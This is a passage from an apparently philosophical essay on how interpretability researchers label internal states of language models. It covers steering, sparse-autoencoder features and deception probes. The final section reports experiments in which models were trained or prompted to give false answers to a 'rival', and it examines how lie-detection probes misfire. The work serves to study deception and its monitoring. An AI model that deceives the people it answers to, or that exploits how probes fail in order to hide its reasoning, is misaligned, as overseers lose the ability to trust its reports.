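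Egan could accept every result of this test: the state normally occurs with verbs, it occurred here with a noun, and changing it improved the answer. Calling this occurrence a mistake also requires a standard of success. Harding takes that standard from the task the researcher specifies, to avoid deciding whether a model's states mean anything apart from human interpretation. Both sides can therefore use her criteria, but the criteria can't settle their dispute.

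Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects to tying representation to one task. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city, not only from the station to one shopping centre. For a state to represent a feature, Yetman instead requires that the state carry information the system can exploit, that exploiting it enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and that the state help cause that behaviour.

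Yetman also drops the misrepresentation criterion, because someone can succeed with an inaccurate representation or fail with an accurate one. A map that gets only the highways right is good enough for a driver who uses only highways, and an accurate map doesn't help someone who holds it the wrong way round. These examples show that misrepresentation doesn't always explain failure. But a map can be inaccurate, so the examples give no reason to think that a state could represent something without being able to get it wrong.

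A label such as "believes that Paris is in France" needs even more evidence. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) requires that the representation be accurate, coherent across related claims, uniform across topics, and used by the model.

### Directions for languages

Interventions support some labels well. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) looked for directions that separate English from Chinese in two small language models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Srivastav collected activations from 20,000 pairs of sentences with the same meaning and, at each layer, selected whichever of the main directions of variation best separated the two languages.

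Without steering, Qwen answered English prompts with no Chinese. When Srivastav steered it strongly towards Chinese at layer 18 of 24, 99.4% of the characters it wrote were Chinese. Steering with random directions of the same size produced only 2.7% Chinese characters. In one example with the Llama model, steering changed the language of a refusal from Spanish to English, but the model still refused the harmful request. Harding's test for use requires this kind of selective effect.

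Ablation gave a more limited result. Removing the direction at Qwen's early and middle layers did not change how much Chinese the model wrote. Removing it at the last layer cut the proportion of Chinese from 89% to 17.6%, but steering at that layer also tended to make the model repeat itself.

The label "Chinese" could still mean either that the text so far is in Chinese or that the model should write Chinese next. Srivastav found the direction by comparing texts but tested it by what the model wrote, and that test supports the second meaning better than the first. An instruction to write Chinese can't be inaccurate, even if the model ignores it. The study therefore gives good evidence of correlation and of an effect on behaviour, but little evidence that the state could be wrong about anything.

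*LangFIR* (2026) leaves the same choice open. Ablating two features for a language in Llama 3.1 8B made the model worse at predicting text in that language and hardly affected its predictions in other languages, except that ablating the English features did almost nothing. Since a text usually continues in the language it began in, we would expect this result under either meaning. Translation would be a better test because the model reads one language and writes another.

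### Labels that fail or depend on the method

Labels for more abstract properties have done worse. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that other researchers' methods would label "reasoning". For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated worked reasoning from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into text without reasoning. This alone activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

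For the remaining features, a language model looked for counterexamples. It wrote passages that activated a feature but contained no reasoning, and it paraphrased passages of reasoning so that the feature stayed inactive. None of the 248 features tested this way passed. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks".

However, a false alarm doesn't by itself refute a label. If a feature represents reasoning and can be wrong, it should sometimes be active when there is no reasoning. If we count every false alarm against the label, we can never discover a misrepresentation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related point that any theory of representation must deal with the disjunction problem, which Burge faced with shadows and cracks.

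The conclusion of Ma and colleagues is convincing because a rival label predicts the behavior of such a feature better. "Phrases that introduce a worked solution" predicts when the feature is active, when it gives a false alarm and when a paraphrase stops it from activating. "Reasoning" predicts only the first of these, so anyone using that label has to treat the rest as errors. The result concerns single features, though, and the researchers accept that a model's information about reasoning may be spread over many of them.

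An inactive feature can also mislead. *DECODE* (2026) describes feature absorption, in which a feature seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions, where another feature is active instead. A feature for words beginning with E might be inactive for "elephant" because a separate elephant feature is active in its place. Someone looking only at the first feature would conclude that the model had not registered the initial E, but that information may still be present.

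A label can also describe when a feature is active without describing what it does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B whose activating passages suggested the name "AI self-disclaimer". When asked about itself, the unsteered model included a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers. Moderate amplification of the feature replaced the disclaimers with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, rather than producing more of them as the label would suggest, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. Further amplification eliminated disclaimers altogether. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports a similar problem, in which steering along one direction promotes a concept in some contexts and suppresses it in others.

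Some labels are true but uninformative. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features that human experts had labelled in two models. About 82% shared a label with at least one other feature, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". The experts' notes show that some of these 101 were active in algebra and others in several languages. All 101 labels may be accurate, but someone who says that a model used "its plural-noun feature" hasn't identified which one.

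McCann also cites a more worrying result by Heap and colleagues. Automatic descriptions score about as well for autoencoders trained on networks with random weights as for those trained on real language models. So a high score doesn't show that a label describes anything the model has learned.

The features themselves depend on the dictionary size researchers choose. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination, and describe the same square with one. The penalty for using many features at once favours the larger dictionary's description, although "blue" and "square" are the simpler parts.

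Leask and colleagues compared autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 features, all trained on the same layer of the language model GPT-2. The larger ones contained finer versions of features in the smaller ones, along with some new features. The researchers then trained another autoencoder to rebuild the 49,152 features of one of these autoencoders from 2,304 more basic parts. An "Einstein" feature was broken down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The rebuilt features captured only about 55% of the variation in the originals, so the breakdown was far from complete. Leask and colleagues conclude that no size of autoencoder gives a unique and complete list of basic features, and advise researchers to choose a size that suits their task.

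This advice sounds like Egan's view of content, but it raises a difficulty for her, because here the researchers' purposes help determine which candidate vehicles they find. Mace and Roskies raised a similar difficulty about neural signals. Egan could reply that the activations are the vehicles and each dictionary only describes them, as maps at different scales describe the same coast. She would then need causal tests to show which description picks out the parts that produce a given behaviour.

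### One direction with two names

Probes meant to detect lying often respond to other things. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists negation, writing style and the probability of the text among the things they have detected instead. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that a standard deception probe flagged harmless requests for fiction. In these cases, the examples researchers used to build the probes fitted more than one label.

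Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a case of this kind in which the two names are easy to separate. A prompt tells a model whether an access flag is 0 or 1, and the model should report the flag truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. If researchers train a probe only on conversations with allies, the direction it finds could mean "the flag is 1" or "the answer to give is 1". The two always agree in those conversations and always differ when the model is talking to a rival.

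One of the models was Gemma-2-9B, which Jayabahu trained with rewards until it gave rivals a false answer every time. A probe trained on conversations with allies scored 0.006 at the final layer when tested on conversations with rivals. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen case where the flag is 1 above one where it is 0, so guessing gives 0.5. This low score does not show that the model had hidden or lost the truth, because the same probe scores 0.994 as a measure of the answer to give, and a probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the flag perfectly.

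The probe trained on allies doesn't always track the answer to give. It scored 0.815 for the flag in a Llama model that gave rivals the same answer whatever the flag was. The training examples were equally ambiguous in both cases, so no one could have told from them which label would fit.

The following applications of Egan, Shea and Burge to this experiment are inferences from their general views. If there were only the conversations with allies, Egan would let researchers choose the label that suits their purpose. Someone checking whether the model remembers its prompt might prefer "the flag is 1", and someone explaining its output might prefer "the answer to give is 1". The conversations with rivals leave much less choice. In the Gemma model, the label "the flag is 1" would make the state wrong nearly every time, whatever the researcher wanted to explain. Egan can accept this, because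 correlations are part of her theory. But researchers can then choose by purpose only between labels that the evidence hasn't yet separated, such as the answer that the game calls for and the answer that the model is about to give, which coincide as long as the model makes no errors.

Shea would ask what the training rewarded. The Gemma model gained 1.5 points for giving a rival a false answer and lost 2 for giving a true one. A state that matched the rewarded answer would have helped the model with both allies and rivals. This favours "the answer to give is 1" as the state's content, provided that the model uses the state when it answers, which Jayabahu did not test. The model also needs the flag to work out its answer, so Shea could give the content "the flag is 1" to a different state that carries this information.

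This approach is harder to apply to models that never trained on the game. A Gemma model that had only been told to deceive rivals showed nearly the same reversal, with a score of 0.015. Harding, who connects her criteria to Shea's account, thinks it is unclear whether picking something up from a prompt should count as the kind of learning that sets functions. Labels such as "Paris" also raise the question of whether training gives a state a function that concerns the city or only the word. According to *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (2024), Mollo and Millière argue that language models can acquire functions that involve the world.

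Burge would ask whether the state has accuracy conditions that an explanation needs. The flag is explicit in the prompt, and Jayabahu accepts that the direction may carry only a copy of it. Burge would probably call that registration, as with the retina's filter. It would be closer to a perceptual constancy if the same direction tracked the flag whether it was stated, implied or written in another language. Burge could also look for a state that resembles a belief, which would have to play a part in inferences. The label "The answer to give is 1" might describe something more like an intention than a perception or a belief.

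Further experiments could favour one name over the other. The table gives predictions that follow from each name, for a model that plays the game well and uses the state.

| Test | If the state means "the flag is 1" | If it means "the answer to give is 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Record the state with a rival | active when the flag is 1 | active when the flag is 0 |
| Increase it with an ally | the model answers 1 | the model answers 1 |
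| Increase it with a rival | the model answers 0 | the model answers 1 |
| Increase it and ask something else about the flag | the reply changes | the reply stays the same |

The right label may also change from one layer to the next. In the models where the ally-trained probe reversed at the final layer, ally-trained probes at earlier layers ranked the flag perfectly with rivals too. This would be expected if the model first stores the flag and later computes its output, but confirming that would require interventions at both stages.
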